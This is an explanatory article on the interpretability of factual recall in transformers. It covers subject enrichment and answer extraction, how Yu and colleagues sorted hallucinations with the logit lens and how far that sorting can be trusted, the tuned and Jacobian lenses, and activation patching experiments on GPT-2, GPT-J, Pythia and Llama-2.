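# Why language models get facts wrong: missing subject knowledge versus failed answer extraction

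## How a transformer recalls a fact

Large language models answer many factual questions from memory. Training stores associations between names and attributes in a model's weights, the numbers that define the network, and a prompt can lead the model to recall them. Often the model recalls the wrong one. A factual error, which the research literature also calls a non-factual hallucination, is an answer that contradicts real-world facts. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside neural networks, have tried to find where in that computation the right answer is lost.

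*Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two errors. Given a prompt about Orica, a multinational company based in Australia, the model answered "January" instead of "Australia". Given "Toulouse is the twin city of", it answered "Paris", when Bologna, Chongqing or Atlanta would have been correct. The model may have stored almost nothing about Orica, whereas it had stored plenty about Toulouse, perhaps including the twin cities, and picked the wrong item.

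### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the network design behind these models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28.

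A layer never replaces a vector; it adds to it. If h(l) stands for the vector at one token position after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

This equation, which leaves out some rescaling, appears in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) and in much of the later work on recall. The term h(l−1) is the vector output by the layer below.

The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head scores the current position against itself and every earlier position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, which can change the information being copied, and adds the weighted mixture to the current position's vector.

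The term m(l) comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the sum h(l−1) + a(l) by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. (In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP starts from h(l−1) alone.) Many researchers think of the MLP as a memory in which each row of the first matrix matches some pattern in the incoming vector, such as the name of a company, and the corresponding column of the second matrix holds the vector to add when that pattern appears.

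The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Because every layer only adds, the final vector is a plain sum of the starting vector and all the contributions since:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

This lets researchers examine a single contribution by itself, or delete it and see what happens to the answer.

After the last layer, L, the output layer compares the vector at the last position of the prompt with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J. This gives each token a score, and the output layer converts the scores into probabilities. In the experiments on recall, the most probable token counts as the model's answer.

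Researchers split a fact into subject, relation and object. In "The capital of France is Paris", these are France, capital and Paris. The architecture constrains how a model can get from the subject and relation to the object. The output layer uses only the last position, and only attention moves information between positions, so anything that depends on the subject's name has to reach the end of the prompt through attention. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last token of a name is the first position with access to the whole name. When the relation follows the subject, as in the Toulouse prompt, whatever the layers add at the name can't depend on which attribute the prompt is about.

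### From name to answer in three steps

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) explains how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. One of its prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

In a process called subject enrichment, early layers add facts about the subject to the vector at "Music", the subject's last token. These facts vary widely and don't focus on ownership, because the word "owned" comes later in the sentence. In GPT-2, for example, one component of the MLP in layer 20 pushes the vector towards a cluster of words that includes Technologies, Apple, iPod, cloud and software.

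Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position, "by". Geva and colleagues traced this with gradients, which measure how much a small change at each position would alter the final score for "Apple". The token "owned" matters in the first few layers, then its influence appears to pass to the last position. The tokens of "Beats Music" continue to matter until much deeper in the network.

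In the next step, answer extraction, attention heads in the upper layers attend from the last position back to the subject, select the object that fits the relation, and copy it to the last position. By the final layer, the answer depends almost entirely on that position.

Most of the evidence for this sequence comes from experiments that disable parts of the network. Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions across a window of layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the network. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% in lower layers. So the relation reaches the last position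 before the decisive information about the subject does. In a further test on GPT-2, they blocked all but one of the subject's tokens at a time. The model usually kept its prediction if the remaining token was the last one in the subject's name. Otherwise, the prediction typically lost at least half its probability.

Part of the 60% is an artefact. GPT-style models do badly whenever the last position cannot attend to the first token in the prompt, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank to 40%. The peaks for subject and relation still appeared at different layers, so the order of events holds even if the 60% figure is too high.

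To see what had built up at the subject by then, they used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate vector into a ranking of words by passing it through the model's final output layer. For the subject "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 include Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark. They then took the 50 top-ranked tokens for each subject and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, excluding common words. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to almost 50%. The name's raw token vectors, averaged before the first layer, gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of this material.

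Geva and colleagues tested which part of the layers supplies information about the subject. They set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers, and in a separate run did the same to the attention outputs. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share of subject-related words at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

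Attention extracted the answer more often than the MLPs did. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's, there was at least one layer where the top word in what attention added at the last position was the model's final answer. For the MLPs, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. Attention also raised the answer's rank. In the subject's own vector, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average, below many other associations, while in the attention output it ranked first.

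Extraction needs information from both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2, the extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the rest of the prompt. Geva and colleagues also gave the attention heads a subject vector from an early layer, before enrichment was complete, and extraction dropped by up to half. This may be the most useful of these results for studying errors, because it shows that extraction depends on enrichment.

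This account is incomplete. Almost a third of GPT-2's correct answers show no extraction by attention, so other routes exist. Some facts also seem to be stored in the attention heads themselves. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights map a token of the subject's name to the answer. One such head, in layer 37 of GPT-2, maps "iPod" to "Apple". This makes the division between storage in MLPs and retrieval by attention less clear. The logit lens is also only an approximation, especially in early layers, though that alone can't easily explain the sharp effect of removing the MLPs.

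Other work supports this outline but disagrees about some of the parts. Meng and colleagues had already found, using a different intervention, that the MLPs of GPT-2's middle layers matter most at the last token of the subject, and that attention matters more at the end of the prompt. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) finds that enrichment still finishes in the early-to-middle layers of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, though loading a single fact takes several layers. It also describes how early attention prepares for this by gathering the pieces of a name into its last token.

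*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, factual associations are located more in attention than in the MLPs. This need not contradict the result on Qwen3 8B. Hochman and colleagues treated each layer as a single unit, so their experiment shows how deep into the network enrichment continues, but not whether attention or the MLPs perform it. The evidence for the order of the steps seems stronger than the evidence for which component carries out each one.

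### Where recall can break

Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly. Yu and colleagues used the same account of recall to ask what a wrong answer would look like if one of the steps had failed.

An enrichment failure is a factual error in which the right object was never strongly present at the subject. The early layers add little or nothing useful there, so even heads that work well in the later layers have no good candidate to select, and the model produces some other word. An extraction failure is a factual error in which the right object was present at the subject but the model produced another. For example, the vector for Toulouse may contain the right object, "Atlanta", along with "Paris", "France" and many others, and the later layers can still select the wrong one. The first version of the study by Yu and colleagues uses the terms early-site and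 late-site hallucinations. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the second version, renames them knowledge enrichment and answer extraction hallucinations and sorts the errors by a different test.

The three steps yield only two kinds of failure because a lost relation counts as an extraction failure. If "twin city" never properly reaches the last position, the heads have a rich description of Toulouse but nothing to indicate which part to extract, so the model is likely to output the strongest association. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that in many of the late-site examples from GPT-2, the model seemed to ignore the relation and give a name closely tied to the subject, or even the subject itself.

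An enrichment failure means that the right object did not load on that prompt. The fact may still be encoded, meaning that the model holds it in its weights whether or not a given question brings it out. A fact stored in the heads that carry their own name-to-answer mappings might never show up at the subject, even when recall succeeds. An enrichment failure also does not show that the later layers were working properly. Yu and colleagues note that poor enrichment makes extraction worse too.

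From outside, the two failures look the same. Either way the output layer produces a distribution over tokens and the most probable one is wrong. "January" for Orica does look like ignorance, and "Paris" for Toulouse looks like a mix-up, but few errors are that obliging. These come from GPT-2, with the cause that Yu and colleagues assigned to each in the first version of their study:

| Prompt | Right answer | Model's answer | Failure |
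|---|---|---|---|
| Mantecadas, that was created in | Spain | Japan | Enrichment |
| Asprey's headquarters are in | London | New | Enrichment |
| Opgezwolle was developed in | Netherlands | Belgium | Extraction |
| Germany shares its border with | Luxembourg | Russia | Extraction |
| Israel maintains diplomatic relations with | India | Israel | Extraction |

Someone reading only the answers could not sort these errors by type with any confidence. "Japan" for a Spanish pastry and "Belgium" for a Dutch hip-hop group are both wrong countries. "New" is presumably the start of "New York", a sensible guess for a luxury jeweller's head office, yet it is an enrichment failure.

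Supplying or strengthening a fact should help a model that cannot load it, but a model that loads the fact and then fails to select it should need a better selection step. Telling these cases apart requires examining the model's internal states. The logit lens can show whether the right object had risen in the ranking at the subject. Activation patching can test whether a given part of the network is responsible for the error, by replacing an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run and checking how the answer changes.

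### The facts used as test questions

Most of these experiments draw on two related collections of fill-in-the-blank facts. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel to test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. It contains 328 hand-checked patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. For example, two patterns for the network that broadcast a television series use "originally aired on" and "premiered on" before the blank. The facts that fill the patterns come from T-REx, a large set of subject-relation-object triples matched to Wikipedia abstracts. Graduate students checked a sample of the paraphrases and accepted 95.5% of them as valid.

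The wording of a prompt considerably affects whether a model gives the right answer. BERT-large, an older model that fills in masked words, named the right object for 48.1% of facts when Elazar and colleagues used one standard pattern per relation. For 65.7% of facts, at least one of the available patterns produced the right object. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, and a single right answer is not conclusive either, because always naming the most common object for each relation, regardless of the subject, would have scored 23.1%.

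For the second version of their study, Yu and colleagues took about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, keeping only relations where each subject has a single correct object. This makes errors easy to define and rules out prompts like the Toulouse one, which has several correct answers. (For such prompts, the first version accepted any object listed in Wikidata, the public database of facts.) A prediction counts as correct if it matches the beginning of the true object. By that standard, Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, answered about half the prompts correctly, while GPT-J and Pythia, another open model, answered about a quarter correctly.

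Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel to test whether an edit to a model's weights really changes a fact. Its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement, such as medicine for Pierre Curie's field, and includes two paraphrases of the prompt. It also has ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original object, which the edit should leave unchanged. For example, an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's city should leave the Louvre in Paris. Studies of recall can ignore the false replacement and use the ordinary prompt with its true answer. Geva and colleagues did so in 2023, as did Hochman and colleagues in 2026, with 2,000 prompts per model.

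The two-failure account covers only answers that have to come from memory, since both collections give the model a bare prompt with no reference text. A model can also contradict a document the user supplied. Researchers call such output unfaithful, as opposed to non-factual. This is a different problem because the right object was already in the prompt, so the weights did not have to provide it. Even for answers from memory, short templates with one-word completions differ greatly from ordinary use, and Yu and colleagues caution that models may behave differently on longer, more natural inputs.

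## Sorting wrong answers with the logit lens

Yu and colleagues sorted tens of thousands of wrong answers into enrichment and extraction failures based only on how high the right object ranked when they applied the logit lens at the subject's name. By this measure, missing subject knowledge accounts for 22% of the errors in one model and 67% in another. These percentages are only as reliable as the logit lens, which works badly in some models and layers.

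### From a vector to a ranking

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It works in four steps:

1. Take the running vector h(l) at some token position after layer l.
2. Rescale it with LayerNorm, the normalisation step that the model uses just before its output layer.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W_U to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
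4. Sort the tokens by score, or turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

In symbols,

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) · W_U

Since each layer only adds to the running vector, the model's real final scores are

LayerNorm(h(l) + a(l+1) + m(l+1) + … + a(L) + m(L)) · W_U

The lens therefore gives the scores the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way.

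The logit lens's output isn't guaranteed to make sense, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2. Layers that only add to a vector tend to preserve its coordinate system, and penalising large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones. In the largest GPT-2, the top-ranked words typically went from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", and the top guess later became the correct "oregressive".

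In that example the lens is applied where the model is about to produce the word, but Yu and colleagues applied it at the last token of the subject's name. There the model is predicting whatever follows the name, which after "Asprey" might be "'s" or "was". If "London" ranks high at "Asprey", that is a by-product of the facts the layers have loaded. The model can predict the next word without ranking "London" high, so a low rank is weak evidence that the fact is missing. *PatchLens* (2026) notes more generally that information a model uses later may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

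### Two scores and a 1% rule

Yu and colleagues ran their roughly 80,000 ParaRel prompts through an instruction-tuned Llama-2 (7 billion parameters, 32 layers), Pythia (6.9 billion, 32 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). They considered only tokens beginning with a capital letter as possible answers and took the most probable one as the model's prediction. They discarded a prompt if none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised.

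They also changed what goes into the lens. Instead of the whole running vector, they used only what one component adds to it, and defined two scores. The object score measures how strongly the MLP in layer l pushes the subject's vector towards the true object o:

I_m(o) = e_o · LayerNorm(m_s)

Here m_s is the MLP's output at the last subject token and e_o is the object's vector in the output matrix. This is the logit that the lens would give the object.

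The preference score measures whether attention favours the true object over other things the model associates with the subject:

I_a(o) = a_T · (e_o − ē)

The vector a_T is the attention output at the last position of the prompt. Yu and colleagues computed ē by averaging the output vectors of the 100 tokens with the highest object scores for that subject. A positive preference score means that attention pushes the output towards the true object more than towards the average competitor. The model can still answer wrongly when the score is positive, because one strong competitor is enough to cause an error.

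The sorting rule uses only the MLP outputs. For each wrong answer, Yu and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by object score at each layer and recorded the best rank that the true object reached in any layer. They called the error an extraction failure if that rank was in the top 1%, and an enrichment failure otherwise. The top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for Pythia and GPT-J, which have larger vocabularies.

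| Model | Prompts kept | Accuracy | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50,682 | 0.497 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 41,387 | 0.248 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32,477 | 0.266 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The best evidence for the rule comes from the correct answers. For the vast majority of them, the object reached the top 1% of the ranking in at least one layer, while for many of the wrong answers it never did. That difference would be hard to explain if the ranking had nothing to do with stored facts.

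But the rule has no test for a failure of extraction. It assigns errors to that group by elimination, because the object ranked well and the answer was still wrong. The object may have appeared too weakly for any later layer to use, or in an MLP output that had no effect on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as correlational rather than causal for this kind of reason. (Yu and colleagues did follow up with patching experiments, which intervene on the model directly.)

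The wording of some prompts also makes the two steps harder to separate. Yu and colleagues interpret a high object score as a sign that the model loaded the object before it processed the relation. That works for "Honda RA272 is produced by", but not for another of their sample prompts, "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", where the relation comes first. The layers at "Horta" can already take the relation into account, so a high rank for "Dutch" could reflect some selection as well as enrichment.

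The dataset also contains errors. The appendix to the published version lists "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" as an extraction failure because the model answered "Russia" and the dataset's answer is "Germany". Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. Two other sample prompts have the lower-case answers "glove" and "protein", which the requirement for capitalised objects should have excluded. If any such prompts stayed in, the model could not have answered them correctly. Yu and colleagues do not estimate how common these problems are. The same appendix lists 12 relations with a total of 9,543 queries, so the 80,000 prompts are presumably about eight rewordings of each query. If so, one bad label can produce several false errors.

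### What the layer curves add

Yu and colleagues also plotted each score's average by layer for correct answers, enrichment failures and extraction failures. In the early and middle layers, the MLPs added significant object information for correct answers and extraction failures, and much less for enrichment failures. By the preference score, attention distinguished the true object from its competitors when the model answered correctly, but did so poorly in both kinds of failure.

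Part of this pattern follows from how they formed the groups. They selected the enrichment failures because the object ranked low in the MLP outputs, so its average score there was bound to be low too. The similarity between extraction failures and correct answers is more informative, because it shows that the MLPs processed the subject in much the same way on average, whether or not the model produced the right object.

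The attention curves provide more independent evidence, because the rule never used attention. But a model that answers wrongly must have favoured the wrong token somewhere, and attention near the end of the prompt is an obvious place to see this. The low preference scores among enrichment failures fit the claim that poor enrichment leaves attention with little to select. They would also appear if the lens had missed the object and the failure was actually in attention. The scores vary a lot in size between models, so the curves can be compared only within a model.

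### Passing by chance

An object that the model has stored no information about could still reach the top 1% in one layer by luck, and with 32 layers there are 32 chances for this to happen. Yu and colleagues did not report a chance rate, so the following estimate is not theirs.

Suppose that an unknown object has a random rank in each layer, and that the layers are independent. The probability of missing the top 1% in one layer is 0.99, so the probability of reaching it at least once in 32 layers is

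1 − 0.99^32 ≈ 0.275

or about 27.5%. For GPT-J's 28 layers it is about 24.5%. The rule would mistake that proportion of true enrichment failures for extraction failures.

To correct for chance passes, let b be the probability that an unknown object passes, and let u be the true share of errors in which the object was missing. The observed share of enrichment failures is then E = u(1 − b), so u = E / (1 − b).

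| Model | Enrichment failures, as reported | After correcting for chance | Extraction failures that chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.1% | 30.5% | 11% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.2% | 41.7% | 16% |
| GPT-J 6B | 67.3% | 89.2% | 67% |

Under these assumptions, extraction failures remain the majority in Llama-2 and Pythia, but they almost disappear in GPT-J because chance would account for two thirds of them.

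Real layers are not independent. Each MLP's input vector differs only slightly from the previous layer's, so a token that ranks low in one layer will often rank low in the next. If all 32 layers produced the same ranking, an unknown object would have one chance instead of 32, and b would be 1%. If they behaved like eight independent layers, b would be about 8%, and Llama-2's corrected share would be 24%, close to the reported figure. Considering only this dependence between layers, the 27.5% estimate of b is probably too high.

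The assumption of random ranks is more worrying, and it errs in the other direction. The objects in ParaRel are mostly countries, cities, languages and companies, and a few of them account for many of the facts. If the MLPs tend to promote country names after product names, "Spain" might reach the top 1% in some layer for almost any product name. It would then pass for mantecadas, a Spanish pastry, even if the model had never encountered the word. The rule would record an extraction failure although the model had loaded nothing specific to mantecadas.

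One could test for this by keeping "Spain" as the object, replacing mantecadas with products from other countries in the same prompt, and counting how often "Spain" still reaches the top 1%. That proportion is the real value of b for this object and relation. If it is 5%, the appearance of "Spain" at "Mantecadas" is some evidence that the model connects the two, but if it is 70%, the appearance is very little evidence. If b averaged 50% over the dataset, the true share of enrichment failures would be 44% for Llama-2 and 60% for Pythia, twice the reported shares. Yu and colleagues report neither this control nor results for cut-offs other than 1%.

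There is some reason to expect b to be well below 70%. The Wikipedia comparison by Geva and colleagues showed that many of the top 50 words at a subject's last token are specific to that subject. But the rule covers several hundred tokens, and many of those below the top 50 could be generic.

### The puzzle of GPT-J

Pythia and GPT-J are similar in size and accuracy, yet GPT-J's share of enrichment failures is more than twice as large. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may have less general world knowledge than newer models. If so, its slightly higher accuracy is surprising (26.6% against Pythia's 24.8%).

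The two accuracies come from different sets of prompts, because the filter requiring a capitalised token among the top 50 removed about 59% of the prompts for GPT-J and 48% for Pythia. Measured against all 80,000 prompts, Pythia is only slightly ahead, with about 13% correct to GPT-J's 11%. The filter could also have changed the mix of errors, although it's not clear why it would leave GPT-J with so many more unknown subjects.

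Yu and colleagues don't discuss training data. Both models are generally understood to have been trained on the Pile, a public text collection from the research group EleutherAI. If so, the facts they store should overlap heavily, and something other than training data would have to explain a twofold difference in missing knowledge.

The technical details of the rule explain little of the 37-point gap between the models' reported shares. Both models have the same cut-off of 502 tokens. GPT-J has four fewer layers and so fewer chances to pass, but under the independence assumption this changes b by only three percentage points.

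A difference in how often unknown objects pass could explain much more. If b were, hypothetically, 10% in GPT-J and 60% in Pythia, the corrected share of enrichment failures would be about 75% in both models. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore produce the reported figures if the lens promoted countries and cities more readily in one than in the other.

GPT-J might also store more of its facts where the object score doesn't measure them. The score covers only MLP outputs at the subject, but some attention heads map a name directly to an answer. Geva and colleagues found this more often in GPT-J than in GPT-2. The rule would count an object from such a head as missing. This problem would be worse in the Qwen-based models in which *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* located facts mainly in attention.

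The lens does not seem to fail completely on GPT-J, since the objects of correctly answered facts mostly reached the top 1%. But these are likely the facts that the model represents most strongly. A lens that worked poorly on GPT-J could still detect them and miss weaker ones, which are probably common among the errors. GPT-J's 67% therefore most plausibly includes both missing knowledge and knowledge that the lens failed to show, in unknown proportions.

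### The tuned lens

The logit lens fails on some models and not on others. Belrose and colleagues found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, from an older family of EleutherAI's open models, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a modified form that kept the last transformer layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top-ranked word in more than half the layers was often the input token. They report no result for GPT-J.

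They also measured the lens's bias, its tendency to favour certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities over many passages, then used KL divergence to measure how far apart the two averages were. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In contrast, the average final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. Bias in the lens could make "Spain" rank high for every product.

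Belrose and colleagues give two explanations for these failures. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so the output layer receives an unfamiliar kind of vector when the lens leaves their contributions out. And the same information may have different coordinates at different depths, which they call representational drift. Their remedy, the tuned lens, has a small trained correction for each layer:

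TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers (it is unrelated to the chance rate b above). The matrix A(l) translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained A(l) and b(l) to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not the right answer, training does not push them to encode facts that the model lacks.

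The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models tested. Belrose and colleagues checked whether it relied on the same information as the model by removing directions from the running vector one at a time. In layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

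Later work gives a better idea of how much the early layers suffer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, counting how often the top-ranked token was correct:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The logit lens missed two thirds of what the tuned lens found in the first layer, and the gap closed only at the end.

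Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2 7B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at Pythia's first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues interpret these early tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has enough context. With the logit lens, tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the early layers instead. The researchers conclude that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers are hard to trust.

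They also tested whether the tuned lens itself was biased towards common tokens by retraining it on Pythia with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. Even then, "the" was the top prediction in the early layers far more often than comparable tokens.

These results don't show the direction of the bias for an object such as "Spain", which is common for a place name but much less common than "the". *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, found that a constant term in GPT-2's output layer has a correlation of 0.656 with how common each token is. Under the logit lens at layer 0, subtracting the term moved the right token's median rank from 43 to 910. The test used only 60 prompts, but the shift is large enough to move an object across a cut-off of 502. This is another reason to measure the chance rate with swapped subjects instead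 of calculating it.

### Would a better lens change the result?

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens only approximates what a component encodes, particularly in early layers, and recommend that future work try the tuned lens. Subject enrichment happens in the early and middle layers, so if the lens misses objects there, the rule counts too many enrichment failures. Chance passes and generic objects make it count too few. Nobody has measured either error for these three models, so it's unclear whether the reported shares are too high or too low overall.

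Recent comparisons suggest the choice of lens can matter less than these criticisms imply. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an exploratory test on 100 yes-or-no prompts and found little effect on its results. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the internal vectors that language models compute for images. The tuned lens increased the share of interpretable vectors by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of language and vision models, but did worse than the logit lens in the other three. Neither study looked for a fact's object at the subject's last token, so both are weak evidence about sorting factual errors.

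A tuned lens would not fit the sorting rule very well. It learns its corrections from running vectors, whereas the rule uses the output of a single MLP. More importantly, it is trained to match the model's next-token prediction at each position. At "Asprey", that prediction would be "'s" or "was", so training does not teach the lens to preserve "London" unless the model is about to produce it. A tuned lens could therefore be better than the logit lens at showing the model's next word but worse at showing the facts loaded at the subject.

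A tuned lens is more appropriate at the last position of the prompt, where the next word is the answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used one there to test whether wrong answers settle in later layers than right ones in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They usually did, but the effect was small. 97% of the correlations between being wrong and settling late were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. So the layer at which an answer settles is a poor guide to whether it is correct, let alone to which kind of failure produced it.

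The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suits the subject position better in principle. Its formula resembles the tuned lens's:

JacobianLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

Researchers at Anthropic obtain the matrix J(l) differently. They compute how a small change to the vector at one position would alter the final vectors at that position and every later one, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts. A token ranks high if the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce it now or later in the text. If the vector at "Asprey" tends to make the model produce "London" several words later, "London" should rank high under this lens.

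Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens finds meaningful content in earlier layers, where the logit lens gives uninterpretable results. A set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) includes an independent replication of some of Gurnee and colleagues' findings on an open-weight model. In the forum post on GPT-2, however, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also did worse for tokens up to five positions ahead at the layer tested. That Jacobian lens was fitted on at most 150 sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about Llama-2 or Pythia.

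Even in the Anthropic study, the Jacobian lens gave noisy and largely uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of the model (about the first ten layers of a 32-layer model). Like Yu and colleagues' rule, it also scores single tokens, so the score for an object such as "New York City" depends on the rank of "New". None of these studies has used a newer lens to re-sort the original errors.

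## Testing the two causes with activation patching

Because the logit lens can't establish causes, Yu and colleagues also tested the two groups of errors with activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another. They found that enrichment failures depend mostly on early-layer MLPs at the subject, and extraction failures on late-layer attention at the end of the prompt. This is fairly good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence that the early layers lacked knowledge in one group, because patching locates vectors that carry a wrong answer and can't directly detect a missing fact, which has no vector.

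### Restoring a right answer

The method adapts causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to study correct answers. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer read the name properly and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
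3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but force one vector back to its clean value, then let the rest of the network run as usual.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If one vector restores much of the lost probability, it must carry information the model uses to produce the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the largest GPT-2 model predicted correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points on average at layer 15. To test the role of the MLPs, the researchers restored a vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors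 from the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect had depended on those MLPs.

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer usually did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. This showed that MLPs mattered at the subject (6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention) and that attention mattered at the end of the prompt. The last token of the subject's name was not always decisive. For example, the important token for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters was "Mitsubishi".

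### Restoring a wrong answer

Yu and colleagues reversed the procedure. Their first run produces an error, the noise makes the model less wrong, and the third run tests which vector brings the error back. They measured the error with a log-ratio:

y = log [ p(wrong object) / p(right object) ]

A positive y means that the model prefers the wrong object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three runs give the following:

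| Run | Log-ratio | Probability of the wrong object relative to the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | y = 2.0 | 7.4 times |
| Noise on the subject | y′ = −0.5 | 0.6 times |
| Noise, with one original vector put back | y″ = 1.1 | 3.0 times |

The noise lowered the log-ratio by 2.5, and the restored vector raised it again by

y″ − y′ = 1.1 − (−0.5) = 1.6

So the indirect effect is 1.6, and this single vector accounts for 64% of what the noise had removed.

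Yu and colleagues used this formula in the first version of their study, posted in March 2024. The June 2024 version uses y″ − y instead, which gives 1.1 − 2.0 = −0.9 for the same runs. A vector with no influence would leave the log-ratio at −0.5 and score −2.5, while one that fully restored the error would score 0. The June version describes the result as the decrease in hallucination, but on that reading the least relevant vector would appear to reduce hallucination the most.

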